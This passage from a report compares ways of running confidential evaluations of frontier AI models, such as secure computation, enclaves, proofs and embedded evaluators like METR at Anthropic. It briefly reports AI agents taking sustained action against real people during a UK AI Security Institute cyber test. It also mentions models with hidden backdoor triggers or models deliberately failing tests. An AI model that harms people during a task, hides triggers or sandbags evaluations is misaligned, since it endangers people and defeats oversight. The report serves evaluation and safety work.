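### An evaluator with direct access

MPC, enclaves and proofs all require the firms to decide in advance what to compute. A trusted evaluator inside the company can look at the evidence before deciding which questions to ask. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it could in principle compare competitors without showing them one another's models.

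METR's recent work at Anthropic is the most detailed example of what such access can provide. It concerned the pace of AI research rather than one model's skills, but that pace is one of the things Jared Kaplan wants developers to track. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models for the work.

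METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. If rivals had agreed on a formula beforehand and computed it in secret, they would have received one of these numbers without learning how much it depended on the formula.

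The evaluators could also compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote internally. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A test that released only one bit, whether the factor was below two, would have hidden how close the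 estimate was to two.

METR scrutinises what the company gives it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR criticised the sample size and wording of a staff survey Anthropic had relied on.

The public saw much less than METR did. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, since competitors would be among the keenest readers. But nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check whether the missing evidence supports the conclusion.

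METR had negotiated some protection. It could disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and shared its highest-level conclusions freely. This resembles identifiable abort in that readers know something is missing and who removed it, although the missing part is evidence and not the result. The developer still chooses what to remove after it knows what the evaluator has found. In an MPC run, the firms agree on what the output will include before anyone knows the score, although a party may then withhold all of it.

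A rival can't stop an assessment of this kind, but the developer can refuse the evaluator access, end that access early or fail to mention relevant data. A contract can reduce the danger of access ending early by giving the evaluator a right to publish its conclusion, or at least to report that its work was cut short. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it, so readers depend on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

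Direct access is also useful when a test could get out of control. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. It paused its highest-risk tests, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). An enclave without an internet connection would have prevented this kind of harm, but staff can't monitor commands that the enclave hides from them. The ability to stop a run is an advantage here, because a person who can see what an agent is doing and stop it is an important safeguard against unexpected behaviour.

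An evaluator may need to look inside the model too. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes several levels of access, from black-box, where the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs, to white-box, where it sees everything. At the levels in between, an evaluator can examine the model's internal signals, for example to look for a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. This could reveal that a model with a dangerous skill is failing the test on purpose, which a score alone may miss.

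*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes giving evaluators deep access to a model without handing over its weights. The model would run in sealed hardware, the evaluator would query its internal signals through a standard interface, and a filter would limit how much information could leave. According to the proposal, the underlying hardware is ready for use, but developers would still have to build and test the interface. If it works, an evaluator could investigate a model in depth while holding less information that it could leak.

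### The four arrangements side by side

| | Whom the firms must trust | Who can stop the result | Feasible models and tests | Best for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC without an honest majority | No other participant with the weights or hidden test, provided that the protocol and its mathematical assumptions hold | Any participant, possibly after reading the score | Published runs reach 13 billion weights, with semi-honest parties; a loss test on a frontier model may be possible for millions of dollars | A short test between rivals who will trust neither an outsider nor a chip manufacturer with their secrets |
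| Enclave | The chip manufacturer, the host's physical security and the software | The host, possibly after reading the score; a public record and an enclave at each firm can prevent the early look | A small commercial model so far, with clusters needed for the largest; question sets, free-form answers and simulated agent tasks | A hidden test of a hidden model at nearly normal speed |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof system; the test's owner must also let the developer read the questions | Only the developer, after reading the score, unless a task needs a rival's computer | 400 billion weights in a mixture-of-experts model; loss tests and question sets, with agent tasks possible in principle | Checking a reported score, or using a new test once |
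| Evaluator with direct access | The evaluator's honesty, competence and security | The developer, by refusing access or redacting evidence; the evaluator, by not publishing | Any model that the developer can run; all kinds of test, including long agent tasks and inspection of the model's internals | Questions that no single score can answer, and tests that need human supervision |
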